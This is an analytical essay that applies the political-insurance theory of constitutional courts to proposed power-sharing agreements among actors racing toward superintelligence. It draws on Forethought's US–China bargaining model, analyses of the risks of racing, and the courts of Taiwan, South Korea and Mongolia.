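# Why actors racing for decisive AI advantage might precommit to share power

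## Why rulers who may lose accept limits on power

Political insurance is a limit on power that people accept while they hold power or hope to win it, because the limit will protect them if they lose. Scholars of comparative politics use the idea to explain why governments create courts that can strike down the government's own laws. The same reasoning may apply to the companies and states competing to build AGI (AI that matches people at most valuable work) and then superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). If the first to get there could dominate everyone else, each competitor could end up with nearly everything or very little. All of them might then do better to promise, before anyone knows who will win, that the winner will share power.

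A competitor can have good reasons to sign a promise to share power but no reason to keep it after winning. Research on courts is relevant to both decisions, and it is easiest to understand in its original setting.

### The puzzle

Nearly three-quarters of the constitutions in force provide for constitutional review, according to Ginsburg and Versteeg in *Models of Constitutional Review*, and many of those constitutions belong to non-democracies. Yet a government that can pass and repeal laws has an obvious reason to dislike a court that can overrule it. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that no law can bind a sovereign who is free to repeal it. Levinson (2011) raises a modern version of this problem in *Parchment and Politics*, asking why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit on a war that he and most of the country think vital.

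Lawyers tend to answer that the courts would stop a president who exceeded legal limits. For Levinson, this leaves unexplained why the president obeys the courts. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Self-imposed limits are a form of precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one may later prefer not to perform. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. It is much less clear what could bind a government.

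### The insurance argument

Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, proposed that politicians protect independent judges when they expect elections to continue and do not expect to win them all. Such a party expects to spend some years in opposition, when it will want judges who do not answer to the government. A party that expects to govern indefinitely benefits more from judges it can manipulate.

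Japan is the standard illustration. The Liberal Democratic Party supplied every prime minister from 1955 to 1993, and Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, found that judges who deferred to it in politically important disputes got better posts. (The fit is imperfect: judges remained under tight management after the party lost its electoral lock, a complication that Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2005) take up in *The Case for Managed Judges*.)

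The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg applied the argument to the writing of constitutions in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (2002). He treats it as a two-stage game in which politicians choose the institutions and then fight an election whose result depends partly on luck. A strong court will constrain the winner and protect the loser, so drafters will want one if they think they may lose, but not if they are confident of winning. Ginsburg adds that the court can make possible bargains that would otherwise fail, just as insurance lets merchants sign contracts that would be too risky without it. His 2003 book, *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, develops the argument through three Asian cases.

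Ginsburg distinguishes this insurance account from an older explanation by William Landes and Richard Posner, in which legislators want independent courts so that their own promises will be worth more. In that explanation politicians intend to limit themselves, whereas in the insurance account they intend to limit a future government they do not control, and accept limits on themselves in order to do so. If courts exist to make promises believable, they should be strongest where one party dominates, since the smaller parties will demand protection from it. If they are insurance, they should be weakest there, because the dominant party does not expect to need protection.

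Ginsburg puts the choice as an inequality: drafters will choose judicial review if the probability of losing, multiplied by the cost of losing, exceeds the cost of having the court. Strictly, only the part of the loss that a court would actually prevent should count, since courts can fail. With that correction, a party should insure when

chance of losing × loss avoided > premium,

where the premium is whatever the party gives up, now or in victory, in return for protection in defeat.

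Suppose a governing party is deciding before an election whether to create a constitutional court. Winning without a court is worth 100 points to the party, and winning with one is worth 90, because the court would block some of its laws. Losing without a court is worth 0, because the new government could cancel everything the party has done and rewrite the electoral rules. Losing with a court is worth 40. The court therefore leaves the party 10 points worse off if it wins and 40 points better off if it loses, and the party has to weight each difference by the chance of that outcome.

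| Chance of losing | Expected loss avoided | Expected premium | Create the court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 in 5 | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 9 | No |

Now suppose that the party's leaders would go to prison if it lost, and that the court would spare them a loss of 200 points. Even if the chance of losing is only 1 in 10, the expected benefit of the court is 20 points. This is more than the 9 points the party gives up by accepting the court, so it should accept.

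Most of the research after Ginsburg concentrated on the chance of losing and treated the severity of the loss as fixed. Epperly and Zeng (2025), in *The Demand for Insurance*, object that people buying insurance also consider how much they could lose. Footballers in the top and lower leagues run similar risks of a career-ending injury, but the top players buy far more cover because they have far more to lose. Severity varies a great deal in politics too. By 1970, more than 60% of Venezuela's post-war leaders had suffered prison, exile or death after leaving office, compared with 12.5% in Costa Rica and none in India. The premium, which is what rulers give up by accepting limits on their power, surely varies as well, but Epperly and Zeng know of no one who has measured it, and they treat it as constant.

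Rulers who may lose power also fear different things. In *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance*, Dixon and Ginsburg (2017) distinguish policy, power and personal insurance. Policy insurance keeps a successor from reversing the old government's policies. Power insurance protects political access, so that a party that loses one election still has a fair chance at the next. Personal insurance protects former leaders from retaliation, especially politically motivated prosecution. Personal insurance matters most where defeat is most dangerous, and it does not depend on democracy. Ginsburg wrote in 2002 that "autocrats have no need for judicial review", but Davis (2025), in *The ‘Case’ for Independent Courts*, argues that autocrats who see a higher risk of losing office become more willing to tolerate independent courts because they fear what may follow. If Davis is right,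 the argument applies to any ruler who can lose power, with or without elections, which makes it easier to extend to companies and states in a race.

### Two doubts about the demand for insurance

A ruler in danger may instead use every available means to avoid losing. In *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies*, Popova argues that intense competition in new democracies hinders independent courts. She draws on a comparison of Ukraine, where politics was growing more competitive in the late 1990s and early 2000s, with Russia, where it was growing less so. An incumbent who may soon lose has much to gain from a compliant judge. This seems to be more than a local exception, because the insurance inequality treats the chance of losing as fixed, while a ruler in a close contest could put money or effort into improving the odds instead of into insurance.

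The other doubt is that politicians may want only the appearance of limits. In a working paper on Japanese judges, Ramseyer and Rasmusen observe that a ruling party would ideally have courts that were subservient but had a reputation for independence. The reputation would make the government's promises believable, and the subservience would leave its power intact. Agreeing to a limit is therefore weak evidence that a ruler intends to obey it.

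### Why a winner would comply

No drafter knows who will govern after the election, so all of them prefer a bargain that will hold, even those who would try to break it after winning. Ginsburg acknowledges this difficulty and answers that constitutions are hard to amend and courts are hard to manipulate. Levinson's puzzle remains, because a sufficiently powerful winner may be able to do both anyway.

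Repeated elections provide a better answer. If the party in the example has won, the court takes 10 points from it this term, and it could keep those points by dismantling the court. But at even odds of winning the next election, the party gains an average of 15 points next term from having the court, because the court prevents 20 points of expected loss and takes away 5 points of expected gain. A party that looks one term ahead, and knows that it could not rebuild the court in time, should leave the court alone if it values next term's points at more than two-thirds of this term's.

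Stephenson's formal model turns this kind of reasoning into a set of conditions. He treats an independent judiciary as a device by which competing parties enforce mutual restraint, and he finds that they will go on supporting it only under certain circumstances:

- **Competition continues.** If the party's chance of losing the next election drops to 1 in 5, the court is worth nothing to it next term and the 10 points saved today decide the matter.
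- **Courts are moderate.** If judges block so much that the premium rises from 10 points to 30, the court is worth only 5 points next term, and the party saves 30 by removing it.
- **Parties look ahead.** A government that cares only about the present term has no reason to pay for protection in the next one.
- **Parties are risk averse.** They prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

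Ginsburg says that his version can do without risk aversion. His example of a risk-averse party is one that would take a guaranteed year in office over a one-in-four chance of four years. A party indifferent to risk, he says, would still want a court if it were more likely than not to lose. That is true of one party, but two rivals cannot both be more likely than not to lose. If the court merely moves 40 points from the winner to the loser, one side's average gain is the other's average loss, and they will not both sign. They can both gain if points matter more to a side that has few of them. The example above implicitly assumed something similar, since its court saves the loser 40 points but takes only 10 from the winner.

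Rasmusen and Ramseyer (2001), in *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?*, likewise attribute judicial independence to parties alternating in power and playing the same game repeatedly. More generally, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, describe vetoes and upper chambers as ways to make each group better off staying in a democratic bargain than defecting from it. In all of this work, the winner complies because of what could still happen to it, such as losing power.

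### A winner who cannot lose

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep them from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in discussions of superintelligence. It is uncertain whether AI will give anyone such a lead. The possibility makes a promise to share power attractive, but whoever gained the lead would no longer have the usual reason to keep that promise.

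In the example, the winner's chance of losing the next election falls to zero and stays there. The court then takes 10 points from the winner every term and never benefits it. Patience helped to sustain the bargain between alternating parties, but now weakens it, because a patient winner puts more weight on the future terms in which it could keep those points without the court.

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal that both sides want today fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. James Fearon (1995) used the idea to explain why rational states sometimes fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off, and Robert Powell (2006) emphasised large, rapid shifts in power as the cause. A rising state may sincerely promise a declining one that it won't exploit its future strength, but it cannot offer any assurance that will still bind it once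 it is strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it can.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies the problem to AI. It considers an agreement in which the United States and China divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise end up ahead. Once one side is confident that it could take most of the resources by defecting, it has a strong selfish reason to do so. Reputational damage and sanctions help enforce ordinary treaties, but they would not deter a state too powerful for others to punish. One remedy the paper discusses is for both sides to grow at the same pace, so that no single breach is decisive and each can still retaliate. In effect, this would restore Stephenson's condition of continuing competition by preventing a decisive winner from emerging. Forethought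 concedes that this could fail if the key technologies are easy to amass in secret.

Even if a state has a permanent lead over other states, its leaders can still lose office at home, so they may want courts, fair elections and protection from prosecution. But these safeguards do little for a foreign rival unless they also protect foreigners.

### What the winner could share

A sharing agreement is a promise that the winner will give others part of its resources, profits or decision rights. A restraint agreement limits or delays what the parties build and leaves open who holds power afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a restraint agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI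 training and restrict dangerous AI research until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The parties could agree to this without agreeing on how to divide the gains. Restraint might still help sharing indirectly, if it kept rivals close enough together that each had something to fear from the other.

Resources are the most direct thing to share, as in Forethought's fixed division between two great powers. A promise of profits is narrower because a company can pledge part of its future earnings and keep full control over what it builds. Competitors could also share decision rights, including votes, vetoes and seats on a governing body, or take turns in office, each with full authority for a fixed period.

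The form of sharing affects what a loser can do about a breach. Someone who receives only a share of profits can do little if the payments stop, whereas a veto gives its holder some power to resist, at least while others respect it. James Madison hoped for something similar from the American constitution. He dismissed written rights as "parchment barriers" and preferred to give decision-making power to people with an interest in defending the limits. Levinson objects that Madison never explained why the powerful would leave those arrangements alone either. When the sides take turns in office, the one that goes second bears more risk, because it must wait through the other's whole term to learn whether the other will step down.

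## The proposed bargain between the United States and China

The fullest version of the insurance argument for AI, in which two great powers divide resources, grew out of a short passage in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything. The two are equal on average, but the gamble leaves the country with nothing four times out of five. They apply the same reasoning to a country that is well ahead, for which 80% of a very large total is much better than an 80% chance of all of it.

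MacAskill and Moorhouse call this opportunity a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the principles of a society without knowing their own place in it. Neither country actually knows who will win, though their ignorance is only partial. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has any incentive to share.

### The model

Forethought's paper of 13 March 2026 models the comparison. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. The two countries agree on the odds, and each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources. Utility is therefore the base-10 logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase adds 1 point, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning is worth 4 points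 and losing 0.

If p is the probability that the United States wins, its expected utility is 4p and China's is 4(1 − p). Reversing the logarithm gives each side's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values exactly as much as its gamble:

United States: 10^(4p) units

China: 10^(4(1 − p)) units

At even odds each side expects 2 points, which is the utility of 100 units. Either would therefore give up its half-chance of 10,000 units for any sure amount above 100, and an even split offers 5,000. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

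surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds this comes to 9,800 units. It shrinks as one side pulls ahead, because the favourite demands more:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

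Some deal suits both sides unless one is certain to win, but if the United States has a 99% chance of winning, any such deal must give it at least 91% of everything. An even split suits both sides as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

That range is wide because the logarithm makes the premium small. Under an even split, the winner gives up half its resources but loses only 0.3 of its 4 points of utility, while the loser gains 3.7 points. Weighting each figure by its probability, as in the earlier court example, shows that a country should accept an even split whenever it has more than about a 7.5% chance of losing.

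### Whether to sign early

Forethought also argues that the expected surplus shrinks with time. If both countries use the information they have, they cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction, since they would already have adjusted their estimate. News can still move the odds either way, and a shift away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal shift towards them increases it. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to move this to 70% or 90%. The surplus today is 8,409 units. Next year it will be 9,353 at 70% or 6,016 at 90%, an average of 7,685.

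The leading country may still want to wait. If the two sides always divide the surplus equally, the leader gains on average by waiting, because its bargaining position may strengthen, and the country behind loses. Forethought argues that the country behind can compensate the leader by offering it a larger share of the surplus today, leaving both better off than if they had waited.

The shrinking surplus exaggerates how much the countries lose by waiting, however, because a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units. Suppose two countries have even odds, and news will soon make one of them a 90% favourite. The surplus will then fall by 39%. If they sign a deal after the news and split the surplus equally, the favourite will get 6,989 units and the other 3,011. By this reference's own calculation, each country values an even chance of either share as much as a sure 4,587 units, about 8%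 less than the 5,000 it could have by signing today. The much greater danger is that one country wins before they sign anything, since at even odds the gamble with no deal is worth only 100 units to each.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculations in this part are also original to this report. They use Forethought's payoffs unless otherwise noted and change one assumption at a time, starting with the attitude to risk.

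Economists measure aversion to gambles with proportional gains and losses using an index of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for someone who cares only about the average outcome, 0.5 for someone whose utility is the square root of resources, and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people's index is usually above 1, and American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4.

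| Attitude to risk | Sure amount worth as much as an even chance of winning | An even split fails if a side rates its own chances above |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (0) | 5,000.5 | 50% |
| Square root (0.5) | 2,550 | 70% |
| Logarithmic (1) | 100 | 92% |
| US guidelines (1.4) | 5.3 | 99% |

If the countries are risk-neutral, the bargain produces no surplus at any odds. Their certainty equivalents add up to 10,001 units, one more than the deal provides, because in the model the loser keeps one unit on top of the winner's 10,000. With square-root utility, the surplus at even odds is about 4,900, half of what it is with logarithmic utility. The case for the bargain therefore depends mostly on how quickly extra resources lose their value.

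The bargain also depends on how much the loser would keep without a deal. Suppose the winner would take 9,000 units and the loser would keep 1,000. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each side would now need at least 3,000 units to accept a deal, and the surplus falls to 4,000. An even split fails once either side rates its chances above 73%. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two to three. It also disputes that the winner will take all, since AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable. A small gap keeps the odds close to even, which favours a deal. But if it means that nobody will gain a decisive advantage, both countries have much less to insure against.

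Forethought assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, but they may not. Besides the commitment problem, Fearon's 1995 article gave another reason why rational states fight. Each has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, so both may expect to do well. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply it to AI, whose capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles. They warn that two countries could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

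With logarithmic utility, the two countries can reach a deal even if both are very optimistic about winning. If each puts its own chances at 70%, they can't both be right, since the total is 140%, but each would still settle for 631 units. If both put their chances above about 92% (about 70% with square-root utility), each demands more than half and no division can satisfy them. When only one side is that confident, an uneven deal may still be possible. If the United States put its chances at 95%, it would want 6,310 units, and China would accept the rest if it put its own chances below about 89%.

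American leaders' public statements are not encouraging, though such statements are a poor guide to what leaders privately believe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim from September 2026 that the United States is ahead of China "and all others, and will continue to do so." A government that fully believed this would see no need to insure itself against losing the race. Even a government with private doubts might hesitate to propose a deal, in case its rival saw the offer as an admission of weakness.

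All these figures assume that the winner will honour the deal. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's newsletter summary of the paper, objected that more powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. That risk need not stop a country from signing. With logarithmic utility, a country that has even odds of winning and intends to keep its own promise to split the resources equally does better by signing if it sees at least an 8% chance that its rival would also keep the promise. A country that intends to cheat has even less to lose by signing. In the model, therefore, a country can have reason to sign a deal that almost certainly would not hold.

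### Whether states are averse to risk, and who signs for them

The economic evidence on risk aversion comes from people deciding about their own wealth. For ordinary consumption, the logarithm may even understate how quickly the benefit of extra wealth falls, because someone who already lives comfortably gains little from another fortune. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make this reasoning more important, because total wealth could grow so much that a modest share would exceed what any country has now. In Forethought's model, an even split leaves each country 500 times richer than it is today.

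Governments also want things that a larger total cannot provide, such as rank. If a state cares about its rank, a gain for its rival is a loss for itself, so the two cannot both gain by dividing the prize. President Trump seems to see the stakes roughly this way. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes him as saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". The remark fits the model's premise that the winner takes nearly everything, but it does not indicate that he would prefer a guaranteed half.

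An ideologue may be even harder to satisfy. Forethought notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more linearly, since they could keep finding good uses for them long after meeting their own needs. Someone who wants the whole future to follow one set of values might even prefer the gamble, because sharing power would let a rival system survive. If utility rose with the square of resources, each side would demand 7,071 of the 10,000 available units at even odds, for a combined demand of 14,142.

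It is also unclear whether both countries are in the kind of race that the model describes. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) treats how far China is pursuing AGI at all as a question to investigate. A Chinese government that expected AI to spread gradually through the economy might see little reason to give up anything for insurance against an American victory. It might also doubt that Washington's promise to share was worth much.

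Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, acknowledge that their model treats each nation as one rational actor, whereas the governing party that would sign for the United States is also trying to win the next presidential election. Promising away part of a national victory would hurt the party politically at once, while the bargain's protection might matter only after it had left office.

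A country could also win the race while many of its citizens lose their influence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a system powerful enough to dominate foreign militaries would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Suppose an American thinks the United States has an 80% chance of winning, but that they have only a 25% chance of keeping any influence if it does. They have a 20% chance of being on the winning side, so they should want insurance much more than the president does. A treaty that guaranteed the American government half of all resources would not provide that insurance. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue separately for domestic limits. They say nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but that agreement will become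 harder as people learn who stands to gain.

### The danger of deciding too early

Forethought's main worry is that people would make extremely consequential decisions before they were wise enough. A party might later realise that its reasoning had been poor from the start, whatever the outcome. Forethought distinguishes this from the ordinary regret of someone who buys insurance and never needs it. Its example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich.

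Forethought suggests several protections, mainly for individuals. Society could require proof that the parties understand a deal, create ways to void deals that were clearly ill-judged when made, or cap the share of future resources anyone can commit, for example at 10%.

In a deal between states, the two sides could cap the share they promise and lose surprisingly little of the benefit. Suppose that the odds are even and the winner promises only 10% of its resources. Each country then has an equal chance of ending up with 9,000 or 1,000 units. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is worth as much as a certain 3,000 units, compared with 100 if there is no deal. Even a promise of 1% raises the value to 995. (These figures, too, are this reference's own.) Most of the benefit comes from ensuring that the loser doesn't end up with almost nothing, so two cautious governments could leave nine-tenths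 of the prize for later decisions and still gain a great deal. The winner would also give up less by honouring a small promise. With square-root utility the gains are more modest, and a 10% promise raises the gamble's value from 2,550 units to 4,000.

A review date could also limit the damage from a bad decision. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But if one country is stronger when the review comes, the new terms will favor it, and the weaker country will lose the agreement's protection just when it needs it. Knowing this, both countries might race to be the stronger one by that date.

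Owen Cotton-Barratt took the idea of revisable terms further in a comment on Forethought and finm's Effective Altruism Forum linkpost to the paper (2026). He suggested that the parties could agree on general principles and trust wiser successors to interpret them fairly, rather than decide in advance what to exchange. He also doubted that the paper had covered more than a small part of the possible deals, and guessed that wise ones would look quite different. A LessWrong reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposed that some kinds of agents could do without specific terms and work out what they owed each other afterwards, perhaps because of a more general deal they had made earlier.

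Committing to principles rather than a fixed share reduces the risk of locking in a mistake, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever holds power afterwards. A winner that wanted to keep everything could presumably interpret the principles to allow it. A fixed share may prove wrong, but others can at least see whether the winner has handed it over.

### When the race itself is the danger

Katzke and Futerman argue for cooperation on different grounds. They start from two assumptions commonly used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that under these assumptions, racing endangers the country that races, even if it is ahead.

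A race for decisive AI advantage could lead to war, because a nuclear power that expected a rival's project to neutralise its deterrent would have reason to attack before the project was complete. Secrecy offers little help, since a rival that could not keep up by stealing the research might attack instead. A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. AI would give one state a decisive advantage only if its capabilities improved extremely fast, which is also when methods of control are most likely to fail. Even if control held, the resulting concentration of power could end democracy in the country that won.

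Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Many people instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint gives each side 10 points and mutual racing gives each 1, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification need not be perfect.

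Insurance protects a country only against someone else's victory, but the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe would threaten even a country that was certain to win. Their argument therefore supports an agreement to show restraint, while Forethought's supports an agreement to share power after one side has won. If superintelligence were easy to control and nobody would start a war over it, most of the case for restraint would disappear, but a likely loser would still want a promised share of power.

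Fear of disaster does not always produce restraint, though. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, it will build. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) generalizes this objection. When the winner keeps the prize but everyone suffers the catastrophe, an actor that holds back is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival that goes ahead. The paper's model therefore contains a "suicide region" in which rational actors deploy a dangerous system even though they expect to lose on average, and this region grows as the risk of catastrophe rises.

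Roussel and colleagues fit both possibilities into one model. Two states choose whether to race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced, or to pause, which removes the risk. Their choices depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much better winning is than losing, how large the leader's advantage is and how uncertain the technology is. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is one of four outcomes. In another, both states pause whatever the other does. In a third, the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up. In the last, neither can avoid racing, and this is most likely when the two are nearly level. This is a problem for the insurance argument because the surplus from sharing is also largest at even odds, so both sides may be most tempted to race when an agreement would benefit them most.

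Sharing could weaken that temptation. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix can be used to estimate by how much for two evenly matched states, at the lower of the appendix's two illustrative levels of technological uncertainty. If losing is worth nothing, both states will race unless the harm to them from a catastrophe would exceed about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If losing is worth half as much as winning, as it might be under a sharing agreement, the threshold falls to about 0.3 times, and a mutual pause becomes stable for a much wider range of beliefs about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also recommends sharing the prize, because it reduces the need to deploy first. The effect depends on both states believing that the winner would share.

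A sharing agreement does not protect anyone if a catastrophe happens. If Forethought's two countries agreed to an even split but kept racing, with a 15% chance of a disaster that left each with 1 unit, each would value the deal the same as a guaranteed 1,394 units. Without that risk, the deal would be worth 5,000 units to each. MichaelDickens, another participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread, wrote that if the two governments were willing to cooperate at all, he would much prefer that they agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safely. They could then decide together what it should do.

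OscarD, in the same thread, wanted to combine the two aims in a single superintelligence that the United States and China would build together. He feared that two separate powers expanding into space would threaten each other, fight or waste resources competing, and he thought a joint system could give weight to both countries' values without that risk. The governments might even agree on a process of moral reflection and let the system follow its conclusions. Each presumably believes that its values are right and that honest reflection would confirm this, so mutual optimism would make a deal easier to reach here. He conceded that the proposal is far outside what politicians would currently consider, but he did not think it much less feasible than dividing the resources.

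## Constitutional courts in Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, and the wider statistical record

The bargain between the United States and China remains hypothetical, but people who write constitutions have faced a similar choice many times when deciding how far to limit a future winner before they knew who it would be. Scholars can compare the courts they designed with the politics of the time to check whether fear of losing leads politicians to accept limits.

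### Three courts and the people who designed them

Ginsburg built his 2003 book around the courts of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, and he compared them again in *Constitutional Courts in East Asia* (2008).

The Kuomintang (KMT), Chiang Kai-shek's party, adopted Taiwan's constitution on the Chinese mainland in 1947. Chiang was certain to become president, and the drafters let the president appoint every member of the constitutional court, known as the Council of Grand Justices, with the approval of another branch of government. The justices served nine-year terms and needed the president's favour for reappointment. When they tried to restrain the government in the 1950s, the legislature raised the majority they needed for a ruling. The justices never agreed to hear a challenge to the emergency provisions behind one-party rule, and they suspended elections to the National Assembly, so members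 elected on the mainland in 1948 kept their seats for decades.

The Council grew bolder as the KMT's hold on Taiwan loosened. In 1990 it forced the mainland members to retire and called for new elections, which cleared the way for constitutional reform. This was its most important ruling, but Ginsburg suggests the justices were mainly siding with a rising faction of the KMT against a declining one. From 1994 a new group of justices went further, ending a ban on rallies that advocated communism or secession and forcing a complete revision of the criminal procedure code. After the opposition won the presidency, the Council stopped the new government from halting work on a nuclear power plant.

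South Korea's founding bargain was much more even. Mass protests had forced out the military ruler Chun Doo-hwan, and three factions with roughly equal support negotiated the 1987 constitution in private. Their leaders were Roh Tae-woo, a former general who succeeded Chun, and the opposition politicians Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung. Since none of them could count on winning, they limited the president to a single term, and all three later served one. They also created a Constitutional Court on which no single institution could fill all nine seats, and they let citizens complain to it directly, so a faction that lost the presidency could still get its case heard.

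Few observers expected much of South Korea's Constitutional Court, because an earlier president had dismissed the judges who ruled against him. But in its first case the court struck down a law that gave the state a privilege over private parties in civil suits, and it later overturned laws regularly. It was more cautious with the National Security Act, which earlier governments had used against dissidents, and narrowed the law without abolishing it.

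Roh got less protection than he may have hoped for. Many people believe that Kim Young-sam, who succeeded him as president, had agreed not to pursue Roh and Chun for the 1979 coup or the killing of protesters in Kwangju in 1980. Under public pressure, Kim changed his mind and backed a special law that allowed prosecution after the normal time limit. The Constitutional Court ruled that the limit had expired for the coup, but it let the Kwangju prosecutions go ahead, so it did not enforce the private promise, if there was one. Both men were found guilty and escaped their sentences only through a pardon that Kim Dae-jung, the third negotiator of 1987, supported as president-elect.

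In Mongolia the former communist party, the MPRP, was still strong when the country adopted its constitution in 1992. The new court looked much like South Korea's, except that parliament could reject its first ruling in a case, and the judges then needed a two-thirds majority to make the ruling final. Ginsburg treats this as a control that a dominant party built in for itself, although he also traces it to socialist ideas about the supremacy of parliament.

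| | Taiwan | South Korea | Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power among the drafters | One dominant leader | Three nearly equal factions | One strong party |
| Who chooses the judges | The president, with another body's approval | President, assembly and Supreme Court, a third each | President, parliament and Supreme Court, a third each |
| Direct petitions from the public | No | Yes | Yes |
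| Can the legislature reject a ruling? | No | No | Yes, the first time |

The MPRP lost the 1996 election. The Mongolian court then ruled that members of parliament could not serve in the cabinet, which prevented the winners from governing in the usual parliamentary way. When parliament amended the constitution to get around the ruling, the court rejected the amendments too. The court gave in after about five years, when the MPRP had returned with an overwhelming majority that could routinely reject the court's rulings.

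South Korea fits the insurance argument best, since three rivals who might each lose created a court that any of them could use. Mongolia fits less well, because a party sure of governing had no obvious reason to share appointments or let any citizen sue. Perhaps the MPRP was less confident than its strength suggests. In Taiwan, the lopsided bargain of 1947 explains the court's early weakness but not its later strength, which came with new justices and growing competition.

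Ginsburg developed his theory with these cases in mind, so they illustrate it better than they test it. Croissant widened the comparison to five countries in *Provisions, practices and performances of constitutional review in democratizing East Asia*. He found active courts in South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia but not in Thailand or Mongolia, and concluded that political uncertainty and the spread of power explained the difference better than culture or formal institutions did.

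### Do evenly matched parties build stronger courts?

Ginsburg ran a simple statistical test on 18 post-communist countries. He measured dominance by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs, generally at the first election under the new constitution. He checked whether that gap predicted how many judges the constitutional court had, how long their terms were, and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases to it.

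Where one party was further ahead, courts tended to be smaller, with shorter terms and narrower access. All three relationships fit the insurance theory. They are also evidence against the rival theory that courts exist to make a dominant party's promises believable, which predicts the reverse. Only the result for court size was statistically significant by itself, though an index combining the three features was also significant. Each extra 10 percentage points in the seat gap went with about one fewer judge. On Ginsburg's published figures, the gap accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in court size, but less than a tenth for terms and for access.

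Size is an odd measure of a court's strength, since nine judges may be able to restrain a government as well as 19. Ginsburg justifies it by arguing that larger groups of judges should make fewer mistakes, and that a party that expects to lose wants a court that will spot violations accurately. The index also leaves out parliament's power to reject rulings, so Mongolia gets the same score for access as Hungary, whose court Ginsburg describes as powerful. Mongolia's seat gap in the data is only 20 points, slightly below the median, even though Ginsburg elsewhere treats the country as having a dominant party.

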